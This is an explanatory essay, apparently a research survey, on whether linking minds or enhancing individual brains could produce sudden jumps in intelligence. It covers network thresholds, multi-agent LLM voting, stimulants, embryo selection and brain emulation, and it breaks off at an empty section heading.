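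Danaher and Petersen advise people to try moderate forms of merging before doing anything irreversible. That advice is useful only if people can still leave the merger, and Sotala and Valpola do not know whether two minds that had been joined for long enough could separate without serious damage.

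## Whether gradual linking can cause a sudden jump

Some hopes for linking minds rest on the idea that a gradual change can have a sudden effect, as when cooling water reaches its freezing point and turns to ice. The molecules stay the same, but a small drop in temperature rearranges them. When Vinge wrote that large computer networks might "wake up", he imagined that adding more of the same connections could eventually produce something new.

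Physicists call such changes phase transitions, and not all of them involve a jump. When water freezes, its density jumps from one value to another. As an iron magnet is heated toward 770°C, its magnetism falls very steeply but passes through every value on the way to zero. Networks of people can change in either way. It is harder to tell whether their problem-solving ability changes too, or only something else, such as how far a message can travel.

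### When a network joins up

Around 1960 the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied what happens as links form between randomly chosen pairs in a large population. At first, only small clusters of people can reach each other through a chain of links. Newman explains in *Random graphs as models of networks* that a giant cluster with a sizeable share of the population appears once people average more than one link each.

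If $c$ is the average number of links, the giant cluster's share $S$ satisfies a formula given in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*:

$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}.$$

A person is outside the giant cluster only if none of their links leads into it, and the chance of that is $e^{-cS}$.

| Average links per person | Share in the giant cluster |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Close to 0% |
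| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |

In a population of a million, 450,000 random links give an average of 0.9 links per person, and the largest cluster contains well under 1 per cent of people. Another 100,000 links raise the average to 1.1 and create a cluster of about 176,000 people. The largest cluster's share of the population rises steeply but continuously from zero.

Humanity probably crossed this threshold long ago. Newman writes that a network of people who have talked in the last 60 seconds is probably too sparse to have a giant cluster, while a network of people who have ever talked certainly has one. He also reports that mathematicians had 3.9 co-authors on average and biomedical researchers had 15.5. Adding more links of the kinds people already have cannot cause the same change again.

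Wires between brains would start a new network from nothing, so that network would have its own threshold. If everyone had exactly one partner, however, the average would be one link, but the network would consist only of isolated pairs. Under Newman's more general condition, a random network of people with either one or three links passes the threshold only if it has more than one person with three links for every three people with one.

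#### Simulated jumps that turned out to be smooth

A steep rise can look like a jump in a simulation. In one variation on the random network, a computer draws two possible links at each step, multiplies the sizes of the two clusters each link would join, and adds the link with the smaller product. This keeps clusters small for longer, so many of them merge at about the same time. Simulations in 2009 suggested that, in a population of $n$ people, the largest cluster would grow from at most $\sqrt{n}$ people to at least half the population within $2n^{2/3}$ steps. With a million people, that would mean growing from 1,000 to 500,000 after adding 20,000 links.

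The researchers called their numerical evidence conclusive, but Riordan and Warnke (2011) proved in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous* that there is no jump under this rule or any similar one. Panagiotou, Spöhel and colleagues (2011) proved in *Explosive Percolation in Erdős-Rényi-Like Random Graph Processes* that true jumps do occur under some other rules, which require one end of each new link to come from a restricted set of people.

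#### From reaching people to solving problems

All these results concern who can reach whom. Suppose a problem requires facts held by ten randomly chosen people, and that facts travel perfectly along any chain of links. All ten people are in the giant cluster with probability $S^{10}$, which is practically zero at 1.1 links per person, 10 per cent at two, 54 per cent at three and 82 per cent at four. The ability to solve the problem therefore rises later and more gently than the size of the cluster. Real groups would do worse, since Stasser and Titus's students were all in the same room and still failed to share the facts they needed.

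### Habits that need a group to spread

A fact can spread from one person to the next, but people may take up a new habit only after several others have encouraged them. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2018), in *Simplicial models of social contagion*, showed that this need for reinforcement can produce a true jump. If $\rho$ is the share of people who have a habit, it changes according to

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = -\rho + \lambda\rho(1-\rho) + \lambda_\Delta\rho^2(1-\rho).$$

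The first term represents people giving up the habit. The second represents persuasion by one person, and its strength $\lambda$ rises with the average number of links. The third represents persuasion by two people together in a group of three, with strength $\lambda_\Delta$. When $\lambda_\Delta$ is at most 1, the habit spreads gradually once $\lambda$ passes 1.

With stronger group persuasion, say $\lambda_\Delta = 2.5$, gradual linking has a sudden effect. As people gain links, a rare habit keeps dying out until $\lambda$ reaches 1, then spreads to 60 per cent of the population. If they later lose links, the habit survives until $\lambda$ falls to about 0.66, where its share drops from 37 per cent to zero. Between these two values, the outcome depends on how many people start with the habit. At $\lambda = 0.75$, it dies out if fewer than 20 per cent start with it, and otherwise settles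 at 50 per cent. Iacopini and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated spreading on networks based on recorded contacts in a workplace, a conference, a hospital and a school.

Such a jump would add more to ability for some habits than for others. If a habit raised each user's success rate on some task from 50 to 55 per cent, spreading it to 60 per cent of people would raise the average by only three percentage points. A shared file format or notation could add more, because each user benefits when others use it too. But the equation does not include the habit's usefulness, so a harmful habit would spread in the same way.

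### Does a norm count as intelligence?

Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, use this theory to explain why Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, produced so little joint work. They ran simulations in which some of 100 agents started with a norm and the others could adopt it. In groups of three, agents needed reinforcement from the other members to adopt it. When 5 per cent of agents started with the norm, 1.6 per cent had it at the end, compared with 96.6 per cent when 15 per cent started with it. When 10 per cent did, runs finished at either about 1 per cent or about 96 per cent.

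This is a real jump, but the researchers changed the number of initial adopters and kept the number of links the same. When agents met only in pairs and could pick up the norm from a single adopter, adoption reached about 91 per cent even if just 5 per cent started with it. Requiring reinforcement therefore made the change abrupt mainly by stopping small minorities from spreading the norm, and the highest level of adoption was only slightly above what pairs achieved. Lu and colleagues built this requirement into the group simulations, so the results show its effects but not whether real agents behave that way.

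#### Where Moltbook stands

Lu and colleagues combined several measurements of how a network's members interact into one score. The score is higher when members who meet in pairs also meet as groups, when their circles overlap, and when the members of a discussion are similarly active. Moltbook scored 0.65 because a few very active agents dominated its discussions. Sensors had recorded the contacts among 403 people at a conference, and that network scored 1.25. Lu and colleagues conclude that Moltbook is below the threshold for a sudden change and the conference network is above it.

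The evidence that the networks differ is stronger than the evidence for where the threshold lies. Across 500 combinations of assumptions, the conference network always scored at least one and a half times as high as Moltbook, but only 31 per cent of the combinations put the threshold between them. The researchers also say that Moltbook would need more than 30 per cent of agents to start with a norm, and contrast this with the 6.5 per cent of its posts that received replies. Because one figure is a share of agents and the other a share of posts, comparing them gives little indication of how close Moltbook is to a threshold.

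A further problem is that Lu and colleagues' experiments with 22 language models are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that connections matter more than individual capability. Adoption of a norm about stating one's confidence and numbering one's reasons ranged from almost zero with GLM-5 to almost 100 per cent with GPT-5.4. The researchers stress that equality within discussions was almost identical whichever model they used, but their measure of equality depends only on who joined each discussion, which they had decided themselves.

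#### From spreading a norm to solving a problem

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured norm adoption, not problem-solving. They argue that a society unable to spread even a simple convention could not reason together, which is harder. That seems too strong, because one person may be enough to pass on a solution that anyone can check, and when a team divides its work, a result often needs to reach only one colleague.

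Rapid spreading can also make a group less intelligent. If 15 per cent of people started with a mistaken belief and nearly everyone else suddenly adopted it, the group would become less accurate and lose the independent judgements that make voting useful. To test their claim about intelligence, the researchers could give the same problems to groups above and below the proposed threshold and compare their answers.

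### Simulations of problem-solving itself

*The Human Group Optimizer (HGO)* (De Vincenzo, Giannoccaro and Carbone, 2016) comes closer to testing ability. Each simulated group made 12 yes-or-no decisions, which gives 4,096 possible plans. The value of each decision depended on five others, and each member knew only about half of what was needed to value a plan. Members changed their minds partly to improve the plan as they saw it and partly to agree with each other, and the group decided by majority vote.

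As the pull towards agreement grew stronger, the value of the groups' plans rose sharply around a critical point, and more steeply for groups of 24 than for groups of six. De Vincenzo and colleagues explain that members who lacked some piece of knowledge began to follow those who had it. They then based a search method on this behaviour, which did better with seven interacting members than with seven searching separately. The advantage was greatest when each member knew little.

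Linking could plausibly produce a steep gain this way, but the gain has limits. Performance depended strongly on how much the members knew, and enlarging the group from three to 15 helped only slightly. The critical point matches one in a standard model of magnets, where a very large system changes steeply but continuously. People already influence one another, so many groups may have passed this point before anyone tries to improve their links.

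Other reports of thresholds in collective intelligence are less convincing. In *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Khushiyant (2025) compared simulated agents that had memories with agents that relied only on marks left in their environment. He reports a phase transition at about 0.23 agents per square. But on small grids, the advantage of agents with memories in collecting food shrank gradually as density rose, from 80 per cent to 55, 23, 13 and 14 per cent. On larger grids, the agents that relied on marks had better overall scores at densities of 0.20 and above, but Khushiyant gives no overall scores for lower densities, so the results show no switch in which group did better.

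*Neural-Inspired Multi-Agent Molecular Communication Networks for Collective Intelligence* (2026) treats a peak in mutual information as the sign of collective intelligence. Mutual information measures how much one agent's activity reveals about the activity of others, and it can be high even when the agents aren't solving any problem.

### Error correction

The best case for a real jump in ability comes from long tasks in which a single mistake ruins the result. Someone who makes a mistake on 3 per cent of steps completes a 100-step task without error only $0.97^{100}$, or about 5 per cent, of the time. If three people do each step independently and go with the majority, the step fails only when at least two of them are wrong:

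$$3(0.03)^2(0.97) + (0.03)^3 \approx 0.0026.$$

Their success rate on the whole task is then about 77 per cent. If the three people each did the whole task separately, the chance that at least one succeeded would be only 14 per cent. The gain comes from comparing answers at every step, before a mistake can affect the rest of the work.

A single mind with an error rate of 0.26 per cent would also succeed 77 per cent of the time. The jump therefore comes from greater reliability, which either linking or individual enhancement could provide. Linking has one practical advantage. People who recheck their own work often repeat the same mistake, while a colleague is more likely to notice it.

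Shared mistakes quickly reduce this advantage. If all three people make the same mistake on 1 per cent of steps, and their other mistakes are independent, their success rate falls from 77 per cent to about 32 per cent. Adding more voters who share those mistakes could not raise it above 37 per cent.

#### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate AI agent and repeated the request until one answer led the others by $k$ votes. They also discarded badly formatted answers, because bad formatting suggested that the agent had become confused. The system used relatively small models and completed the puzzle without error.

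If each vote is right with probability $p$ and all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

With votes that are 97 per cent accurate, a required lead of three votes gives almost no chance of completing a million steps without error. A lead of four gives a 40 per cent chance, and a lead of five gives 97 per cent. A few extra contributors are therefore enough here to turn almost certain failure into almost certain success, as the average number of votes per step rises from about three to about five.

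Meyerson and colleagues call this a "multi-agent advantage" because a single agent that tries to produce the whole solution at once fails. But all the votes came from repeated calls to a model, so one model working through the steps several times would do the same thing. The researchers also divided the task into steps themselves, and the method works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step.

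#### The same gain from a better individual

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculated how much a single model gains from small improvements. If its accuracy on each step is $p$, the longest task it can finish half the time is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps. This gives about 23 steps at 97 per cent accuracy, 69 at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent. Three independent voters with 97 per cent accuracy would reach about 262.

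Sinha and colleagues then tested models on keeping a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for much longer than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on the first step. Combining several answers from a smaller model did not produce the same improvement, which suggests that its mistakes were not independent enough. Many models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Giving each step to a fresh agent avoids this problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not have it.

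### Jumps created by scoring

The three voters raise success on the 100-step task from 5 to 77 per cent, but the average number of correct steps rises only from 97 to 99.7. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo used this kind of difference between measures to question reports that language models suddenly gained abilities as they grew. On arithmetic problems, accuracy appeared to jump when only a completely correct answer counted, but the same models improved smoothly when the researchers counted how many digits were wrong. They also made ordinary image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

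Later work showed that scoring does not explain every case. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tests on which models stayed at chance level until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain point, even when a smoother score was used. The same year, Schaeffer and others found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions can be hard to forecast even when a model's underlying predictions improve steadily, because accuracy depends on which wrong answers the model still gives a high probability.

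For linked minds, the choice of score should depend on the purpose of the work. The voters' gain from 5 to 77 per cent is the relevant one for a proof, but the gain from 97 to 99.7 better describes a translation, where most of a slightly flawed text is still useful. Lu and colleagues' simulations used a graded measure, the share of agents with the norm, so their jump is not an effect of scoring. But their tests with language models counted an agent as an adopter once its support passed 50 out of 100, which may exaggerate the differences between models.

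### When more links end the search too soon

Extra links can also make a group worse at solving problems. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated 100 agents searching for good solutions to a complicated problem. Each agent copied a neighbour that was doing better or, if there was none, tried a small change of its own. Well-connected networks did best at first because good solutions spread quickly. Given enough time, poorly connected networks found better solutions because their agents had not all abandoned their own approaches.

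Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the idea with people in 2012. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 searched for the best solution to a problem that should have favoured slow networks, but the networks that spread information fastest did better. Mason and Watts attributed this to how people chose between copying and exploring, which depended partly on the network. Derex and Boyd's participants, by contrast, found the most complex solutions only when they could not see everyone's work.

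The effect of extra links therefore depends on how readily people copy and on whether a good early solution leads away from the best one. Timing also matters. In 2018 Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and Lazer had groups of three look for the shortest route through a set of cities. Groups whose members saw each other's answers only now and then found the best route about as often as people working alone, and their average performance was about as good as that of groups in constant contact. If a network suddenly joined up while its members were copying freely, the variety of their ideas might be the first thing to change abruptly.

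### The analogy with major evolutionary transitions

Biology offers a more hopeful comparison. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described how separate units repeatedly combined into larger ones: genes into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and solitary insects into colonies. Units that had reproduced alone could then reproduce only as part of the whole. Evans and colleagues' history of earlier intelligence explosions relies on a similar idea.

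The brain is strong evidence that linking can create new abilities, since no single neuron can read a map. But neurons start with almost no intelligence, while people already have complete minds. The difference between a neuron and a brain is therefore weak evidence of how much a brain would gain from being linked to others.

These transitions were also slow to produce intelligence. Single-celled life existed for roughly three billion years before animals appeared. Biologists estimate that multicellular life evolved at least 25 separate times, but brains appeared only among animals. Joining cells was necessary for brains to evolve, but it was not enough.

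In 2012 William Ratcliff and colleagues repeatedly selected the yeast that sank fastest in a tube. Within 60 days they had clusters of cells that stayed attached and reproduced as clusters. Later work showed that disabling a single gene can keep the cells together. The change in structure was sudden and had a small cause, but its only benefit was that the yeast sank faster.

Cells in an animal cooperate closely, partly because they have nearly identical genes and can usually leave descendants only through the animal's eggs or sperm. Natural selection then had millions of generations to improve how they worked together. People who linked their minds would still have separate interests, and selection would have few linked societies to act on. Companies and research groups can copy each other's successful methods much faster than genes spread, but they still have to discover those methods by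 trying them.

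## How far a single mind could be enhanced

The other way to raise intelligence is to make each person more able without linking them to others. Most research on this uses IQ tests, whose makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 points, so about two in three people score between 85 and 115. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reports that average scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. Drugs may raise a person's score by about the same amount for an afternoon. Methods that might produce much larger gains do not yet work in people.

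### Drugs and brain stimulation

In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined trials of three stimulants in healthy adults. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations on average and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine had no reliable effect. Those gains would equal about three and two IQ points, and they last only as long as the drug does. Methylphenidate helped most with recall and sustained attention, which are only parts of problem-solving.

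Results on harder tasks are less encouraging. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues asked 40 people to pack a bag with the most valuable set of items that stayed within a weight limit. On stimulants, people spent longer and tried more combinations but chose their moves less well. Those who did best on a placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. In the same year, Sandkühler and colleagues gave 123 people creatine, a cheap food supplement, and estimated a benefit of 1 to 2.5 IQ points, too small to distinguish reliably from none.

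Results for electrical stimulation depend on the method. A 2015 review by Jared Horvath and colleagues found no reliable benefit from single sessions of weak direct current. A 2023 meta-analysis of 102 studies found modest to moderate gains from alternating current. Benson-Tilsen suspects that magnetic stimulation at best removes obstacles to thinking, because people sometimes reach their peak without it. If he is right, magnetic stimulation could help people reach their peak more often without raising it.

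### Why evolution left few easy improvements

If slightly more of some brain chemical made people cleverer without any disadvantage, natural selection could have supplied it long ago. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law, after Daniel Keyes's story about a mouse whose surgically enhanced intelligence does not last. Under this law, a change that raises intelligence must either have a disadvantage or be one that evolution could not make.

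The law has several exceptions. Some old disadvantages no longer matter much. For example, a brain that used more energy would have been dangerous in a famine, but it would be only a small disadvantage where food is plentiful. Evolution also favours whatever leaves more descendants, while people may care more about solving problems. Finally, evolution could not build with metal, wires or mains electricity.

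For genetics, the most important exception is that people can select more strongly than nature does. Every child is born with dozens of new mutations, and natural selection removes the slightly harmful ones so slowly that everybody carries many, but deliberate selection could remove them faster. It would mostly use variants that healthy people already carry, so each has already been tested, though never all of them together in one person.

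### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic usually creates several embryos. It can take a few cells from each, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants. If the parents choose the embryo with the highest score, their expected gain over choosing at random is

$$G = i_n \times r \times \sigma_s.$$

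Here $i_n$ is the expected best of $n$ random draws, in standard deviations above the average, $r$ is the correlation between score and ability among siblings, and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of ability among siblings. About half of the variance in IQ lies within families, so $\sigma_s$ is about $15/\sqrt{2}$, or 10.6 points.

One of the strongest published predictors comes from Herasight, a company that sells embryo testing. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in Britain and 736 in the United States, whom the company had kept out of the data used to build it. Short tests measure ability imprecisely, and after correcting for this the researchers estimated an accuracy of about 0.45 within families. The best of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing among ten embryos should add

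$$1.54 \times 0.45 \times 10.6 \approx 7.3 \text{ points.}$$

People still often cite the table of such gains in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). As *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) explains, they used a spread of 7.5 points among siblings, which gives a gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten. They didn't reduce this further for accuracy, so they were assuming a predictor accuracy of about 0.71.

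| Embryos | Expected best draw | Gain with a 7.5-point spread, as in 2014 | Gain with the 2026 predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15 |

Going from ten embryos to a hundred raises the gain by only about 60 per cent, because each new embryo is less likely to beat the best so far. *How to Make Superbabies*, which argues for much more powerful methods, gives slightly lower figures of 6 points for ten embryos and 11.5 for two hundred.

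Predictors have improved considerably. In 2019 Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated a gain of about three IQ points from choosing among ten embryos, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*, and 2.5 points from choosing among five, according to Medical Xpress (2019). But much of the benefit is lost in real clinics. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, notes that patients typically have about five embryos and that the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. It estimated gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 points for two groups of real patients, when choosing the best of ten embryos would in theory have added three at the time.

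#### What firms sell, and what outsiders can check

According to UC Davis, the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that parents were paying up to $50,000 for genetic tests that included IQ screening. One firm, Nucleus, offers IQ predictions for embryos. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* puts the gain from Herasight's predictor at six to nine IQ points, which is consistent with the formula's result for about six to twenty embryos.

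*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* is more sceptical, arguing that even an ideal predictor of the usual kind would add at most about six points with ten embryos, and that one person's scores on tests a month apart differ by eight points on average. Much of its disagreement with Herasight comes from the correction for imprecise tests. Without that correction, the company's accuracy in the British sample is 0.355, which gives a gain of 5.8 points. The correction is reasonable, since parents presumably want a more able child and not just a better score on a short test, but it makes the headline gain depend on an estimate of how imprecise the test is.

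Other researchers cannot fully check Herasight's result because the company did not disclose how it built the score. The journal's editor acknowledged this when publishing the paper, and one reviewer wanted to reject it for that reason. Herasight repeated the analysis with a score built from public data, which supports the general finding but not the accuracy of its own product.

Independent researchers reported in 2025 that scores for intelligence lost about half their predictive power when used to compare siblings instead of unrelated people. Herasight's score lost only about 12 per cent. If it lost half, choosing among ten embryos would add about four IQ points. The score also works less well outside the European populations used to build it, and its effect is about a third smaller among African Americans. Live Science (2026) warns that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score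 should be before clinics use it, and that companies face few requirements to reveal the studies behind their products.

### Selecting again and again

One round of selection can use only the variation among two parents' embryos. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would choose the highest-scoring embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm in a laboratory, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom expected that this could fit many generations of selection into a few years or less. They estimated gains of up to 65 IQ points after five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten, and up to 130 after ten rounds, although they expected diminishing returns.

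The main obstacle, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese researchers made mouse eggs this way in 2016 and produced healthy pups from them. In 2025 a group in Oregon made human eggs by a different method, putting the nuclei of skin cells into donor eggs. Only about 9 per cent of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and their chromosomes were abnormal. Iterated selection would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them.

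Choosing individual chromosomes could achieve much of this in one step. An embryo inherits 46 chromosomes, and each is one of two versions that a parent could have passed on. In most embryos, the better and worse versions largely cancel out. If doctors could pick the better version every time, the expected gain with the 2026 predictor would be roughly 26 points, ignoring the pieces that each parent's chromosomes swap with each other. Matching that by ordinary selection would take more than ten million embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* similarly predicts a "discontinuously large boost" of about two standard deviations. But nobody can yet read the DNA of a sperm or egg without destroying it.

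### Editing many variants

Gene editing rewrites DNA directly, so it does not depend on which variants an embryo happens to inherit. If each edit added a quarter of a point, 100 edits would add 25 points. But each edit risks damaging the DNA elsewhere. Many variants in a polygenic score are also only markers, which sit near the variants that affect the brain. Selection still works with markers, because siblings inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, but editing a marker does nothing. If only half of the edits changed a variant that mattered, the same gain would take twice as many edits. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many variants at once "may be quite a few years away".

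Editing genes in adults' brains would avoid waiting for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations, because many brain cells would not receive the edits, many of the relevant genes are no longer active in adults, and the best periods for learning have passed. Doctors also lack a good way to deliver the edits.

### People seven standard deviations above the mean

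Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people whose ability is seven standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ of 205. On a normal curve, fewer than one person in 700 billion would reach that level, so probably no one ever has. He chose this target because he thinks building artificial general intelligence safely will require solving philosophical problems that today's population could not solve in the few decades available. He does not aim higher because that would add unnecessary risk.

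His published calculation yields a gain of about 50 IQ points, roughly half the 105 he needs. He starts with a predictor that explains 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, so its accuracy is about one third. Laboratory selection might raise the genetic score by ten standard deviations, which he very roughly estimates would cost $100,000. Ability would then rise by about a third as much, or 50 points. With an accuracy of 0.45, the same selection would add 68 points. Starting with exceptionally able parents would also help, but reaching 105 would still require stronger selection or a better predictor.

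A more basic problem is that researchers estimated these genetic effects by comparing ordinary people, and the effects may not keep adding up far beyond the ordinary range. Breeding results from crops and farm animals suggest that they could. After a century of selection in Illinois, the oil content of one line of maize had risen from about 5 to about 20 per cent, far outside the original range. Chickens from a 2005 meat line weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as chickens from a 1957 line on the same feed, though they had more leg and heart problems. These results may not carry over to human intelligence, because a brain is much more complicated than a chicken's breast muscle and breeders could discard failed lines, which nobody could do with children.

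Within the normal range, the side effects look surprisingly good. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* found that children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder and no more signs of autism. This is reassuring for selection among ten embryos, but it is weak evidence about a person with a combination of variants that has never existed.

The time needed is easier to predict. If the technique were ready in 2040, the first people it produced would turn 25 in 2065. Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably enough time. He sees the largest problem as getting laboratory cells into the right epigenetic state, meaning the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active. An embryo needs the right marks to develop normally, and scientists do not yet know how to set them reliably.

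Finally, IQ may not measure what he wants. He calls it a very imperfect but sufficient proxy for problem-solving. If IQ had a correlation of 0.6 with the ability to solve deep philosophical problems, people seven standard deviations above average in IQ would be about 4.2 above average in that ability, assuming the relationship held at that extreme. They would still be extraordinary, at roughly one in 75,000, but the world already has about 100,000 people at that level. No existing test could measure the difference, because test makers cannot find people at seven standard deviations to calibrate it on.

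### Adding tissue and wiring

Another approach is to add neurons to an adult brain. Benson-Tilsen considers growing more than 100 million neurons in a laboratory and transplanting them. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so 100 million would add less than 1 per cent, and a large gain might require billions. The new cells would also have to connect usefully with the old ones.

Animal experiments show that a brain can use cells transplanted from another species. In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues transplanted human glia, cells that support neurons, into newborn mice. As adults, these mice learned several tasks faster than mice given mouse glia. In 2022 Omer Revah and colleagues found that human neurons transplanted into young rats responded when the rats' whiskers moved. But the mice may have learned faster because human glia are larger and more complex than mouse glia, so a person,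 who already has human glia, might gain nothing from more of them.

Extra tissue may not help if the limit is communication between distant parts of the brain. Artificial wiring within one brain would address that, but it needs far more connections than current implants provide.

### Running a brain on a computer

An emulation would be a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain. If it worked, engineers could run it faster, copy it and test changes on the copies. At a thousand times normal speed, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, claims that physics would allow minds to think tens of thousands of times faster than people do, or more, but it gives no date for an emulation.

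Scientists are a long way from emulating a human brain. In 2024 an international team published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also omits much of what neurons do. Benson-Tilsen says researchers have some understanding of processes in a neuron that take less than a second, but know very little about those that take more than five seconds, which he considers essential for thinking. He also worries that the deeper brain structures that shape people's values would be harder to copy than the cortex, so an emulated mind could be intelligent but have the wrong values.

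A faster mind may still have to wait for processes that it cannot speed up, such as experiments. By Amdahl's law, a scientist who spends 10 per cent of her time waiting for experiments could become at most ten times as productive, however fast she thought. A mathematician would gain much more. Speed also does not guarantee better ideas, although an emulation could try far more of them. Engineers could also look for changes that improved the quality of its thinking.

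### Which gains would be discontinuous?

Ordinary embryo selection has no threshold. A better predictor or another embryo adds a little, and each extra embryo adds less than the one before. Even so, a gain of 7.3 points equals about 24 years of progress at the earlier trend of three points a decade, enough for AI Impacts to call it a moderate discontinuity. But only the selected children would gain, so if parents used the method for 2 per cent of births, the average for that generation would rise by 0.15 points, or half a year's progress at the earlier rate.

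The effect on very high scores would be larger. Among otherwise average families, raising the mean by 7.3 points would more than triple the share of selected children with an IQ above 145, because of the shape of the normal curve. The expected gain for each family would still be modest.

Iterated selection, chromosome selection and large-scale editing could raise intelligence much faster than in the past. A gain of 50 points in one generation would equal about 170 years of progress at three points a decade. Some of the resulting children could be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived if their parents were exceptionally able. Unless the developers kept the children secret, other people would have at least twenty years' notice before they began work.

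Emulation could arrive with much less warning. If the first working version ran at a tenth of human speed and computers doubled in speed every two years, it would take about seven years to reach human speed and another twenty to become a thousand times faster. But if computers were already fast enough when scientists solved the last biological problem, the first emulation could run far faster than a person from the start.

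## Whether many ordinary minds can replace one exceptional mind

Enhancing individual minds would be most valuable if some problems were beyond any number of ordinary people working together. Bostrom thinks such problems exist. In *Superintelligence*, he asks whether an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of Marcel Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. *are corporations superintelligent*, an online article, similarly argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity. Yudkowsky considers the wider gap between chimpanzees and humans. He suggests that chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years, even if a device could copy skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's.

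### Ideas that have to fit in one head

People can divide a search among themselves more easily than they can divide an idea. Someone has to see how the parts of the idea fit together, and if that takes more than any member of a group can hold in mind, adding similar members doesn't help. This limit puts a problem beyond every group of ordinary people only if the problem contains a step that they can't break up, that none of them could complete even with plenty of time and paper, and that they can't avoid by taking a longer route made of easier steps.

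Mathematicians regularly finish proofs that nobody holds in mind as a whole. The classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, fills more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors, most of it published between 1955 and 2004. Defenders of quality can fairly answer that somebody understood each part, and that Daniel Gorenstein had laid out a plan for the whole in 1972. But this means that the size of a problem's largest indivisible part matters far more than its total size, and able specialists could manage every part of this proof. Computers have since weakened even the claim that somebody must understand each part. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to check almost 2,000 cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any flat map.

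The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker evidence about differences between people. In a remark reproduced on organism.earth, Bostrom himself writes that, in a less human-centred view, a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds". He also points out that hunter-gatherer bands isolated from any large civilisation achieve far more than apes do. This supports a gap between species, though even a small band inherits knowledge from many earlier people. Ordinary physics students learn general relativity every year, so they can understand the theory once someone has found it. They probably could not have found it themselves, but the chance of finding something can rise with the number of people looking.

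Yudkowsky notes that an immortal person who could not understand linear algebra could still simulate the mathematician John von Neumann with pencil and paper, one step at a time. The person would get von Neumann's answers without understanding them. A large enough group of patient clerks could do the same, so the argument that many ordinary minds can't replace an exceptional one has to be about what groups can do in practice.

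Easier routes to an idea are hard to rule out. In the 1950s and 1960s, Suraj Gupta, Richard Feynman and others derived Einstein's equations by starting from the quantum theory of particles instead of the geometry of space and time. Their work shows that more than one train of thought could lead to general relativity. But they were far from average physicists, they were working about forty years after Einstein, and they knew which equations they were looking for.

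In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people. Four young chess stars suggested moves to the crowd, and about 5,000 people typically voted on each move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Yudkowsky thinks the crowd played far better than its best individual members could have, but he also takes its defeat as a sign of how badly human minds combine. Few of the voters were strong players, so the match is weak evidence of how well 5,000 masters would play together. Kasparov also had an advantage the crowd lacked, because he could follow his opponents' thinking by reading their discussions.

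### When several people make the same discovery

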